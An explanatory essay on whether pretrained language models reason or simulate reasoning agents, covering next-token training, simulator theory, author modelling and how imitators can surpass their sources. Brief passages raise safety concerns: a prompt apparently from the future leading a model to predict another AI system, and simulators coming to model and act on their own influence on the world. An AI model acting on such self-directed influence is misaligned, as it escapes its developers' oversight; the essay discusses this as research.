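# Do Pretrained Language Models Reason, or Simulate Agents That Reason?

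## What is being asked, and what could be doing the reasoning?

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of existing text. Much of that text records people reasoning, such as proofs, chess commentary, legal arguments, and homework. A network that predicts such text well can also produce more of it, and researchers disagree about what it is then doing. Some think the network reasons, while others think it simulates agents who reason, roughly as a novelist writes out a detective's deductions. On the second view, the reasoning belongs to the character and only indirectly to the network. Which view we adopt affects how we interpret a model's test scores and whether we expect any benefit from training it further on text it has written.

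A base model is a network trained only to predict text, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Suppose we give one the opening of a post on a homework forum, in which a student who has to add 1/2 and 1/3 says they added the numerators and then the denominators. The model continues the post with "2/5", although the correct answer is 5/6.

There is no real student, so the wrong sum came from the network. But as a prediction of what this student would write next, 2/5 is correct and 5/6 would have been worse. The wrong sum is also weak evidence that the network cannot add fractions. A network with no grasp of fractions could reach 2/5 by following the recipe in the post, but so could one that would write 5/6 in a teacher's reply two lines later. Base models can do a good deal of school arithmetic. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always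 Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models did well on grade-school maths problems, and that versions with extra training in following instructions caught up only when the prompt included worked examples.

### How a model produces text

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones by giving each possible next word a probability. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. A wrong answer such as 2/5 is often three tokens, in which case the model produces the wrong numerator and the wrong denominator in separate steps.

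Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Computing these probabilities once from the text so far is called a forward pass. Training sets the numbers that determine the result, mainly the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of these numbers and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

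A forward pass yields only probabilities for the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. In the textbook's example, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If the program draws "all", the next pass gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The resulting text is called a rollout. Another rollout from the same forum post might contain a different wrong answer, the right answer, or a student who gives up.

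The program can also divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In an example from *Large Language Models*, a chapter in an earlier draft of the same textbook, a temperature of 0.1 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.44 to 0.95. A low temperature could make the student's mistake nearly certain without changing the network.

The weights stay fixed throughout. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that chatbots recall a user's name or read an uploaded file by looking up the information in their context, without changing their parameters. If a reply in the forum thread explains common denominators and the simulated student then gets the next sum right, the improvement depends on that text remaining in the input, because a new rollout without it starts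 from the same weights as before.

### The pretraining rule

Pretraining sets the weights. It runs through existing documents and, at each position, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The network always receives the true text up to that point, whatever it predicted earlier, a practice known as teacher forcing. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the observed token:

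L = −log p(observed token)

A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

To reduce the loss, training needs its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the network. At the output this has a simple form. Write zᵢ for the score of token i, pᵢ for its probability, and k for the observed token. Because softmax makes pᵢ equal to exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the loss is −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating gives the result that the online notes *Cross Entropy* set out by cases:

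∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 for the observed token, and pᵢ for every other token

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is observed. The loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.20, and its gradient with respect to the tokens' scores is 0.5, −0.7, 0.2. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient, so the second token's score rises and the other two fall, the first falling more than the third. Subtracting the full gradient from the scores would change the probabilities to about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. Real training adjusts the weights that produce the scores. It uses backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output backwards, to find how the loss depends on each weight. It then averages over many positions and usually takes a much smaller step.

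This rule applies in the same way to a line of a proof, a line of a recipe and a student's wrong sum. Where a document has 2/5, the update makes 2/5 more likely in that place. If the same context occurred many times in the data, and token i followed it in a fraction qᵢ of the cases, the average gradient would be pᵢ − qᵢ, which is zero for every token only when the predictions match the frequencies. A perfect predictor would therefore get the sum wrong about as often as the students who write such posts.

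Long contexts almost never recur exactly, though, so the network has to use the same weights on contexts that were not in its training data. The formula does not specify what computation the network performs on them. If pretraining produces reasoning, that reasoning is part of what carries over from old contexts to new ones.

The same quantity can measure how human a model's predictions are. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) computed it for people's responses in a large collection of behavioural experiments, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. In all three families, the base models predicted people better than the versions with post-training, the later training stages that produce an assistant. A base model probably also imitates the forum student better than a post-trained one does, although the experiments were not forum posts.

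### Three candidates for the reasoner

The word "reasons" could apply to the network during a forward pass, the process that unfolds over a rollout, or the training process. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many steps can build on one another. A pass can still contain more than its output shows. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, with up to 40 examples in the prompt. In one condition, every example had the correct label. In another, every label was wrong, and all items of one class had the same wrong label. GPT-J, a base model with six billion parameters, averaged 65.5% accuracy over 14 datasets after correctly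 labeled examples and 37.4% after incorrectly labeled ones. The model was copying the error pattern, not just getting confused. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label that fit the false pattern about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues then applied the network's final scoring step to its intermediate layers to get predictions from them. For GPT-J, accuracy was similar with right and false examples up to about layer 13, then fell in the runs with false examples. Switching off the layers after the sixteenth raised accuracy on those runs from 37.4% to 47.7% and lowered it by only about 1.5 percentage points on the runs with right examples. The researchers had conjectured that a model given false examples "knows" the right answer and "says" the wrong one.

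The numbers support a weaker version of that claim. Accuracy of 47.7% is still far below 65.5%, and the same operation gained less than three points in GPT2-XL and less than one in GPT-NeoX. A consistent relabelling is also a rule that a model can learn from the prompt, so following it is not clearly an error. The experiment does show that a network can give a wrong output even when its earlier layers were closer to the correct answer, so the output alone is not enough to tell what the network had computed.

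A rollout can continue for as long as the program keeps sampling, and each token becomes input to the next pass, so later passes can start from results that earlier ones wrote. This is one way a chain of thought (the steps a model writes before its answer) can help. How much it helps is disputed. In the discussion under Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), one commenter argues that sampling removes the limit on serial steps. Byrnes replies that each new pass still has to interpret the whole text within its own few layers, using the same weights.

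The student's reasoning is a sequence of steps that belongs to the rollout, because adding the numerators, adding the denominators and stating the result take many forward passes. Different processes can produce such steps. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) asked two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, to invent plausible wrong answers for multiple-choice maths questions, and analysed 240 of the traces the models wrote while doing so. The traces typically began with the correct solution. For (6+9m)/3, one trace gave 2+3m, then described the error of dividing only the first term by 3 and followed it to 2+9m. Most failures came from not finding the correct solution or from choosing badly among the candidate wrong answers. Putting the correct answer in the prompt improved the match with human-written wrong answers by 8%.

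In those traces, the models relied on their competence to imitate incompetence. But both had been post-trained and explicitly told to produce errors, so a base model continuing a forum post may well go straight to 2/5. The imitation may also go no deeper than the answer. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) points out that evaluators usually judge simulated students by how closely their output resembles that of real ones. A student with a real misconception would keep adding the numerators and adding the denominators in the next problem, and might defend the method to a tutor. One matching answer does not show that a simulated student would do the same.

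Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, doubted that generating text token by token amounts to deliberate reasoning. They argued that a model asked to rearrange blocks tends to list moves without stating where the blocks are after each one, and so produces impossible plans. They favoured systems that prompt the same network both to propose a move and to predict the resulting state, while a search procedure chooses among the branches. In such a system, much of the deliberation happens in the program around the network. The failures they listed come from GPT-4-era models and are a poor guide to current ones, but their question about which part of a system does the planning still applies.

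The training process is the least person-like of the candidates. In its plain form, it is a loop of code that computes a loss and adjusts weights. Yet it lastingly changes what the model can do, which neither a forward pass nor a rollout does by itself. The pretraining update has no step that checks the content, so it cannot reject a wrong solution the way a person reading it can. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* that training models on student responses containing misconceptions can degrade the models' own reasoning.

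Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that judging the network by the simplicity of this rule confuses what shaped the network with the steps it runs. Evolution shaped human brains through survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The essay's example is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents quantities such as the position in the line as helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

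This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the network does not reason because it learned by predicting tokens, but it does not establish that the network does reason. Counting characters towards a margin is fairly intricate computation. Whether the network's handling of fractions counts as reasoning depends on evidence about fractions.

### Reasoning about reasoning

Higher-order reasoning is reasoning about one's own way of thinking or learning in order to judge, correct or change it. For example, a student who adds the tops and bottoms of 1/2 and 1/3 to get 2/5 is reasoning about fractions. The student is doing higher-order reasoning if they then notice that 2/5 is less than 1/2 and conclude that the method must be wrong, because adding 1/3 cannot make the total smaller.

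Modelling someone else's thinking is different from higher-order reasoning, which requires a network to examine its own reasoning. Hu and Shu distinguish a level-0 agent model, which plans from its own goals and beliefs, from a level-1 model, which works out the goals and beliefs of another agent. A network that predicts 2/5 because it represents the student's faulty rule would be doing something like level-1 modelling.

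In a forward pass, that would mean the network computes something about its own processing, such as an estimate of whether the answer it is about to give is right, and that this estimate affects the output. An estimate of the student's reliability would not count. In a rollout, it would mean that the text includes a check of earlier steps and that later steps change as a result. The words "wait, that can't be right" are weak evidence of this, because people often write them and a good predictor will reproduce them.

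For the training process, higher-order reasoning would mean using judgements about the model's learning to change the updates, for example by choosing which documents to train on, which of the model's own answers to use as examples, or perhaps the update rule itself. Plain pretraining does none of this. Engineers can build a training loop that does, but then it matters which part of the system is responsible for the learning. Byrnes discusses a proposal to turn what a model picks up from its context into new training data, and says the learning would come from the code that assembles the data and runs gradient descent, not from imitation.

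The forum post leaves three questions open. Is a simulated agent's skill also the model's skill, or can a network simulate both a confused student and a brilliant mathematician when its own abilities match neither? How could a training objective that scores only next-token predictions produce reasoning when so much of the training text leaves the reasoning out? Once a model has learned to reason, can that reasoning improve its later learning, or will training still update the model on a proof exactly as it does on a recipe?

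## What does it mean to say that a pretrained model simulates agents?

When a base model continues the forum thread, we naturally say that it simulates a student. This could mean only that the model writes what such a student would write, or it could mean that something inside the network works the way a student's mind does. The idea of a language model as a simulator comes largely from "Simulators", a 2022 online essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus. The essay is about base models, and its main example is OpenAI's GPT-3.

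### The rule and what it produces

janus starts from the training objective. Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole document:

p(x₁ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

If every next-token probability were exactly right, sampling one token at a time would produce each document as often as the process behind the training text does. Given an opening, the model would also produce each continuation as often as that process does. Pretraining moves the model towards this target, which janus calls the simulation objective.

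The opening of a text could usually have come from many different writers. A few lines about adding 1/2 and 1/3 could come from a confused child, a teacher inventing an example, or someone joking. A good predictor weights each of these possibilities by how well it fits the text. Once the program samples a token, that token also becomes evidence about the writer, even though it came from the model.

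The essay then compares the network to a law of physics. Given the present state, a physical law determines what happens next, or how likely each outcome is. The same law governs rocks, weather and animals, and it has no goals even though some animals do. In a rollout, the text so far is the state, each sampled token is a step in time, and the network is the law. janus calls the network the simulator and the things that appear in the text simulacra. A simulated student is a simulacrum, and so is a simulated weather report, which has no goals.

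This explains some behaviour that looks odd if we think of the network as a single agent. It can write both a thief and a detective who want opposite things, and either character can disappear when the scene changes. The analogy also applies to testing. When a student fails an exam, we learn about that student rather than about the laws of physics, because another student governed by the same laws may pass. janus argues that a wrong answer from GPT-3 is likewise evidence about one prompt rather than about GPT-3 as a whole, and points to reports that changing only the order of the examples in a prompt raised accuracy by up to 30%.

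The analogy with physics fits knowledge less well than it fits goals. A real student's knowledge of fractions is in her brain, which is part of the state that physics acts on. In a rollout, the state is a few lines of text, and most of what the model can bring to fractions is in its weights, which correspond to the laws of physics. janus acknowledges that the split between law and state is different in the two cases. So we cannot assign all the knowledge to the characters, as we would in the physical world. Real students can learn a new syllabus under the same laws of physics, but simulating them may require training the network further, which changes its weights.

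### Any goal, and any skill up to a limit

Janus infers from this picture that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability, and calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis. Getting better at prediction does not make a weak chess player harder to predict, for example. The thesis adapts an older claim from AI theory, the orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. If such agents can exist and their behaviour is predictable, then one predictor could in principle continue the text of any of them.

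Two samples in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrate the part about skill. In both prompts, a person named Pat watches a demonstration in which a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration before, Pat predicts that the bowling ball will land first, and the text goes on to explain the mistake. The same model produced both predictions, but it had already had some training in following instructions, so the samples are only indirect evidence about base models.

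janus concludes that a falling pretraining loss need not make either the network or its characters better at reaching goals, because the loss does not depend on whether the character who wrote a token gets what they want. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes a network so that its actions earn more reward, which tends to make the network itself better at pursuing a goal.

An example in *Janus Simulators*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about janus's theory, counts against the view that the network is itself an agent whose goal is to predict well. A person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might phone a librarian at Oxford to ask what it contains. A GPT model does not try this, though it could probably produce instructions for making the call. Pretraining doesn't reward such actions, because teacher forcing keeps the model's guesses out of the text it has to predict.

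In a transformer, later positions use information from earlier ones, so the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. The network can therefore learn to work out something early because it will be useful later, and some readers go too far when they conclude that it computes each token without regard to later ones. Training still gives it no incentive to change the text itself.

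That incentive might arise indirectly. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* points out that models now write some of the text that later models learn from. As this share grows, a model may come to recognise its own words and model its own effect on the world. This could result from many rounds of publishing and retraining, but the loss in a single round of pretraining does not reward it.

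The thesis covers only what a predictor can simulate, which may be very different from what a particular prompt brings out. It also assumes that training has produced a network that aims its outputs at accurate prediction, even on unfamiliar text. There is a separate dispute about whether the model's own power, which is the upper limit on what it can simulate, can exceed the ability of the people who wrote the training data. It might, since predicting everyone's text may be harder than being any one of its authors.

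### Authors, characters and the world around them

Other researchers have been more specific about what a model has to represent to continue someone's text. Andreas describes writing as a process in which a person with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention and expresses it in words. Training data contains only the words, but an author's beliefs affect everything they write, so a network that estimates those beliefs can predict the text better. Suppose an author writes that they are about to give the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue the text plausibly, the model has to estimate what else someone with that belief is likely to believe.

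Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations help to cause the text that follows. He first tested this on an artificial encyclopedia written by equal proportions of three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of the encyclopedia's articles. Each article contained ten propositions by a single author, who was not identified in the training data.

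The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself. But 31% of the articles the trained network generated were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the remaining 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author 98% of the time.

We can compare that figure with the best possible result. Suppose that A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and that each token is one proposition. An A author's first five propositions would always come from A, while those of an author who believes both sets would all come from A with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Five propositions from A therefore favour an A author by 32 to 1. An ideal reader would misidentify an author only when someone who believes both sets happens to draw all five propositions from the same set, which happens in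 1/16 of those authors' articles, or about 2% of all articles. On these assumptions, the network had kept almost all the available information about its authors.

To test whether the representation affected the output, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A articles. The network then generated A-type text 89% of the time. He also cites Radford and colleagues, who trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's rating was positive or negative. Setting that unit to an extreme value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

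These results are good evidence that text prediction can produce representations of an author, and that those representations can influence the text that follows. But they involve very simple traits, such as a reviewer's mood, which is much simpler than a mathematician's plan for a proof. Andreas also gives an example of a model failing to keep its author consistent. The narrator says she had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

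*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing a chatbot in conversation as playing a character, so that we can say the character is lying or afraid without attributing lies or fear to the underlying system. Its best-known example is twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer the questions without having settled on an object. If the model generates the final reveal several times, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with the earlier answers.

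This prediction does not follow from Andreas's description of human authors, in which the beliefs come first and the words follow. Andreas does note that when we sample from a model, no particular author is fixed at the start, and information about the author builds up as the program adds tokens. In the forum thread, there may be no fact about whether the student understands fractions until the text determines it.

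janus had a reservation about the language of roles, which is that it can suggest an actor behind the mask with aims of their own. Nothing in the game of twenty questions requires one. A later proposal, the persona selection model, describes post-training as a way of picking out one character, the Assistant, from the many that pretraining made available.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that predicting text takes more than a model of its author. The paper accepts the prediction orthogonality thesis as basically right, but it describes the network as a predictor of the world, as seen through a kind of camera. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events into training data: people write things, websites publish some of them, and developers collect, filter and tokenize the results. A prompt is an observation from this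 camera. The model infers what sort of world would have produced it and predicts what the camera would show next.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a model would not simulate only one author at a time, because what people do depends on their surroundings. What a student writes on a forum, for example, depends on the homework, the other replies and the rules of the site. They expect the model to simulate an author's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, because modelling distant events in detail would improve its predictions very little.

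This account makes distinct predictions when something happens to a text after its author has finished. Suppose a forum prints "accepted answer" above a reply because users later chose it as the best. The reply's author did not know this would happen, but a predictor that models how the site works should still expect the reply to be better than average. Andreas's process, which runs from beliefs to intention to words, has no step for this later selection. Likewise, a prompt that seems to come from the future could lead the model to predict text by another AI system instead of a person, which is one of the main dangers Hubinger and colleagues discuss.

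janus's account is the most general of these, and it makes the fewest predictions about the inside of the network. It leads us to expect that ability and apparent goals will vary with the prompt, and that the same model will continue a timetable or a list as readily as a conversation. To support Andreas's claims, we have to open up the network and find a representation that controls the text. To support Hubinger and colleagues, we would need evidence that the model also tracks the surroundings in which people write and the way their text became data. A model could pass janus's test and fail both of the others.

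### Three meanings of "simulate"

These accounts sometimes seem to disagree because they use "simulate" for different things. Simulating an agent can mean that the model writes what the agent would write, with about the right probabilities. It can also mean that part of the model's internal state represents the agent's beliefs and goals and affects the text. Or it can mean that the model's computation goes through stages like those in the agent's thinking.

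A network can produce the same output as a person without following the same steps. Suppose Ana works out 17 × 6 as 60 + 42, while Ben works it out as 120 − 18, and both write only "102". A network that also writes "102" matches both of them, but it may have used Ana's method, used Ben's method or recalled a memorised answer.

We would learn more if the network's predictions matched Ana's and Ben's answers more closely and over a wider range of problems. Ana might sometimes forget to add the 42 and write 60, a slip that Ben's method would not produce. If the network predicted her slips on new problems and Ben's slips on others, it would probably have to represent something about how each of them multiplies. Even then, it might hold a short description such as "sometimes leaves out the units" without working through the multiplication as Ana does. Andreas's classifier shows that a network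 can encode which type of author wrote the text it is continuing, but not that the network goes through anything like an author's thinking.

One argument holds that a system that predicts long-term planners would, at some level of capability, have to simulate them. A network has limited capacity, so it cannot store a separate answer for every situation. If it must predict what a skilled planner will do in many new and difficult situations, the most efficient method may be to start from the planner's goals and beliefs and do the planning. The argument applies less to arithmetic, where a network can use a simple general procedure to get the answer without modeling the person doing the calculation.

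This is plausible for hard planning problems, but it is speculative and does not establish how capable the predictor would have to be. A network might also use a shortcut, predicting a planner's choices well by doing some planning of its own, in a different order and with different intermediate steps. For comparison, GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, forecasts from patterns in past weather, whereas traditional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how they affect one another. Even if a network did reproduce a human's planning in detail, it would be unclear whether this had created a new agent whose goals differ from the human's.

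The way a model fails to match outputs can also be informative. One reader of "Simulators" gave GPT-3 the first two moves on each side of a chess game and took the long continuation as a sign that the model was tracking the board. The moves are legal through White's thirteenth. Black then moves the queen to c8, where Black's own bishop has stood since the start of the game, a mistake that someone looking at the board would not make. GPT-3 had produced moves that looked like an opening without reliably tracking the pieces, although a 2020 model's failure is a poor guide to what later models represent.

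### Objections to the simulator picture

The best-known criticism in the comments on the essay is that nothing in the training loss requires the network to work by simulation. Predicting some text clearly takes another method. Suppose a document shows a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. The writer started with the text, computed the hash, and pasted the two in reverse order. The network has to predict the text from the hash, and it can't do this by retracing the writer's steps, because those steps start with the text. The same critic expected a model to handle hard arithmetic and geography questions mostly by ordinary problem solving rather than by simulating whoever asked them.

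Defenders replied that janus did not make the claim being criticized. On their reading, the simulation is the rollout, with the growing text as its state, and the essay leaves open how the network computes the probabilities for each token. This is a fair reading of the physics analogy, and it means that the essay doesn't support the idea that the network reproduces anyone's steps of thought.

The critic then asked what the simulator view rules out if it makes no claim about the network's inner workings. Any system that moves forward step by step could count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, which plays chess by exploring future positions. A defender answered that AlphaZero cannot take the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and continue the way Carlsen would, because it was trained to win, and that training removes differences between styles of play. A network trained to predict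 moves in many players' games predicts better if it keeps those differences and uses them. This answer is persuasive because it identifies a behaviour that comes from training on prediction and that many other step-by-step systems lack.

It also suggests a practical way to predict what a base model will write, which is to work out what real process probably produced the text so far and what that process would produce next. Its proposer called this rule a good first approximation that fails in obvious cases. For example, a real document may list the prime factors of a huge number, but we should not expect the model to find them. The critic thought the rule did little more than restate the training task. Even so, it leads to different predictions than the assumption that a model always tries to be correct, such as 2/5 for the confused student's post.

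Some supporters of the theory have claimed more than this, describing the learned distribution as the mechanics underlying our world. Commenters objected to that description. LessWrong's *Simulator Theory*, the forum's introduction to the subject, now refers to the mechanics of the process that generated the text. It says we may understand that process as the people writing or the dynamics they write about. The distinction matters because a model can learn how people usually describe a falling leaf without learning how air moves around it.

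Good prediction does not guarantee realistic rollouts either. ryan_greenblatt (2023) argues in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* that a model can predict well and still generate unrealistic long texts. He gives the example of models that fall into repetitive loops which would be extremely rare in the original data. He was not sure how to interpret this observation, but simple arithmetic supports the general point. Suppose a model's average loss is only 0.01 nats per token above the lowest that any predictor could reach. Over 1,000 tokens, the excess adds up to 10 nats. A typical real document of that length would then be about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as probable under the process that wrote it as under the model. A judge who knew both distributions could easily tell real documents from generated ones, even though each prediction was nearly perfect. In a rollout, the model must also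 continue from its own odd tokens, which it never does under teacher forcing. Hubinger said in a comment on the post that he and his colleagues wrote of predictors rather than simulators for reasons like these.

janus's essay "Simulators" cites the Decision Transformer as evidence that a predictor can do better than the behaviour it learned from, but this evidence has not held up. The Decision Transformer learns to predict actions from recorded attempts at a task and the rewards that followed. According to the essay, it had matched the best methods of its kind after training on random behaviour. Researchers who had run it on random data from simulated-robot tasks replied that it reached only 4% of the performance it achieved when it could learn from expert data. A predictor may still be able to do better than the people it learned from.

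## Is a text predictor limited to the ability of the people it imitates?

A base model learns from text that people wrote. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, noted that AI had caught up with people on many tests largely by learning to predict what people would do, and asked whether human performance is therefore the limit. There are two main reasons to think it isn't. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, and a model that learns from many people may be able to combine what they know and drop some of their mistakes.

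### Predicting can be harder than writing

Suppose an author multiplies 83 by 97 and writes "8051 = 83 × 97". The author only had to multiply, but the product comes first in the text, so the network has to factor 8051 to predict "83" with confidence. Trying each prime in turn would take 23 divisions. It is quicker to notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), but the author didn't need to notice this. A computer can multiply two primes with hundreds of digits almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on ordinary computers.

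Yudkowsky (2023), a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used lists of such products in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue that a predictor may need more intelligence than the author it predicts. He also gave the example of a scientific paper's results section, whose writer only had to look at what happened in the experiment, while a predictor has to anticipate it. A person can spend an hour on a rap verse that the network has to predict with one forward pass per token. Making a mistake takes no skill, but predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing them well. An actress who could do this would be less error-prone than the person she played. Yudkowsky concluded that GPT's training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs solved it by thinking as humans do.

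The researcher Jan Kulveit replied under Yudkowsky's post the next day. He agreed that the task's difficulty isn't capped at human level, but he rejected the comparison with being human. Human brains also learn partly by predicting their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Astral Codex Ten draws the same parallel. People predict their sensory input far from perfectly, so the difficulty of a task is weak evidence of what a system trained on it will learn. Kulveit observed that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and we can't infer much about their minds from how hard that is.

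He argues that the important question is how a system with limited resources can best reduce its errors. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistake is often to go through the process that led to it, which would make the network's thinking more like the person's. Random mistakes take so much capacity to predict that a network would do better to use that capacity elsewhere.

Rough arithmetic shows how little a network might gain from learning to factor. Suppose it has to predict the smaller factor of 8051, which is 83, and "83" is one token. That factor can't be more than 89, which leaves 20 two-digit primes. If the network assigns them equal probability, its loss on that token is ln 20, or about 3 nats. Learning to factor would remove nearly all of that loss. But if only one token in a billion begins a factorization like this, the average loss falls by three billionths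 of a nat per token, less than it would fall from learning almost any common pattern of grammar or fact.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a related point with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and moves at random still wins a third of the time, and we wouldn't say that player had done something difficult.

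Yudkowsky answered that he had been rebutting the specific argument that training an AI to imitate human text can't make it smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that this argument is wrong. The factoring example refutes it by showing that a network could still lower its loss after it had matched every author. Whether a real network gets that far depends on its size, its architecture and what else it could learn more easily.

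### Dropping other people's mistakes

A model can also outperform the people it imitates by always picking their most common choice, when that choice is right. Suppose many chess players have faced the same position. They played the right move in 60% of the games and each of four mistakes in 10%. A perfect predictor gives each move a probability equal to how often they played it. A program that samples from these probabilities is right 60% of the time, as the players were, but one that always picks the most likely move is right every time.

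If a model gives the right move a probability of 60% and each of four wrong moves 10%, a low temperature makes the right move more likely, though not certain. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the right move's probability rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%.

Lowering the temperature makes a model worse if most players make the same mistake. Suppose 45% of players find the right move and the other 55% all choose the same wrong one. A model that samples from their moves is right 45% of the time, while a model that always picks the most likely move is never right. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which corrects errors only if people make different ones.

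Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this idea into a theory and tested it. They say that a model transcends its sources when its average score is higher than that of the best expert who produced its data. In their basic setting, k experts respond to the same inputs equally often, so a perfect predictor learns the average of their behaviour:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

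Here fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to input x. The expected score of a sample from this mixture is the average of the experts' expected scores, so plain sampling can't beat the best expert in this setting, however good the predictor is. Sampling at a lower temperature can beat the best expert. It can even help when there is only one expert, if that expert is usually right and makes mistakes at random.

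Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess server. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves as text and the result of each game, but no board, ratings or rules. Each model played 300 games against weakened versions of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

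At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The lower temperature made a large difference in only a few positions. According to Stockfish's estimates, it raised the first model's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make a blunder that most other players would have avoided.

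Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. The variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose, at least in positions that occurred often enough to measure. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a player rated 1500 with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it, and the measure left out most middlegame positions because they occur only once in the data. Zhang and colleagues also say their result shows only that a model can remove errors, and is no evidence that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

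### Combining what different people know

The proof that plain sampling can't beat the best expert assumes that all experts write equally often about every subject. But lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a perfect predictor that samples at temperature 1 would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, on both subjects, beating both experts' test scores without a vote.

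Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They compared it with the removal of errors and with a harder case in which no expert knows the answer. To do this, they invented many facts about fictional people and places, and generated paragraphs in the voices of simulated experts who each had some facts right and others wrong. They then trained small language models on the paragraphs and asked the models about the facts.

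The model imitated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made their errors independently. When it always chose the most likely answer, it answered over 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the correct answer, and the other 80 were spread over many different errors. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%. In the skill-selection test, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote more often about the facts they knew. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate.

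The most familiar way language models exceed individual people is probably the breadth of their knowledge. Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because it models the writing of all of humanity, which is too much for one human mind. But a model can have broader knowledge than anyone who wrote its data and still be no better than specialists in their own fields.

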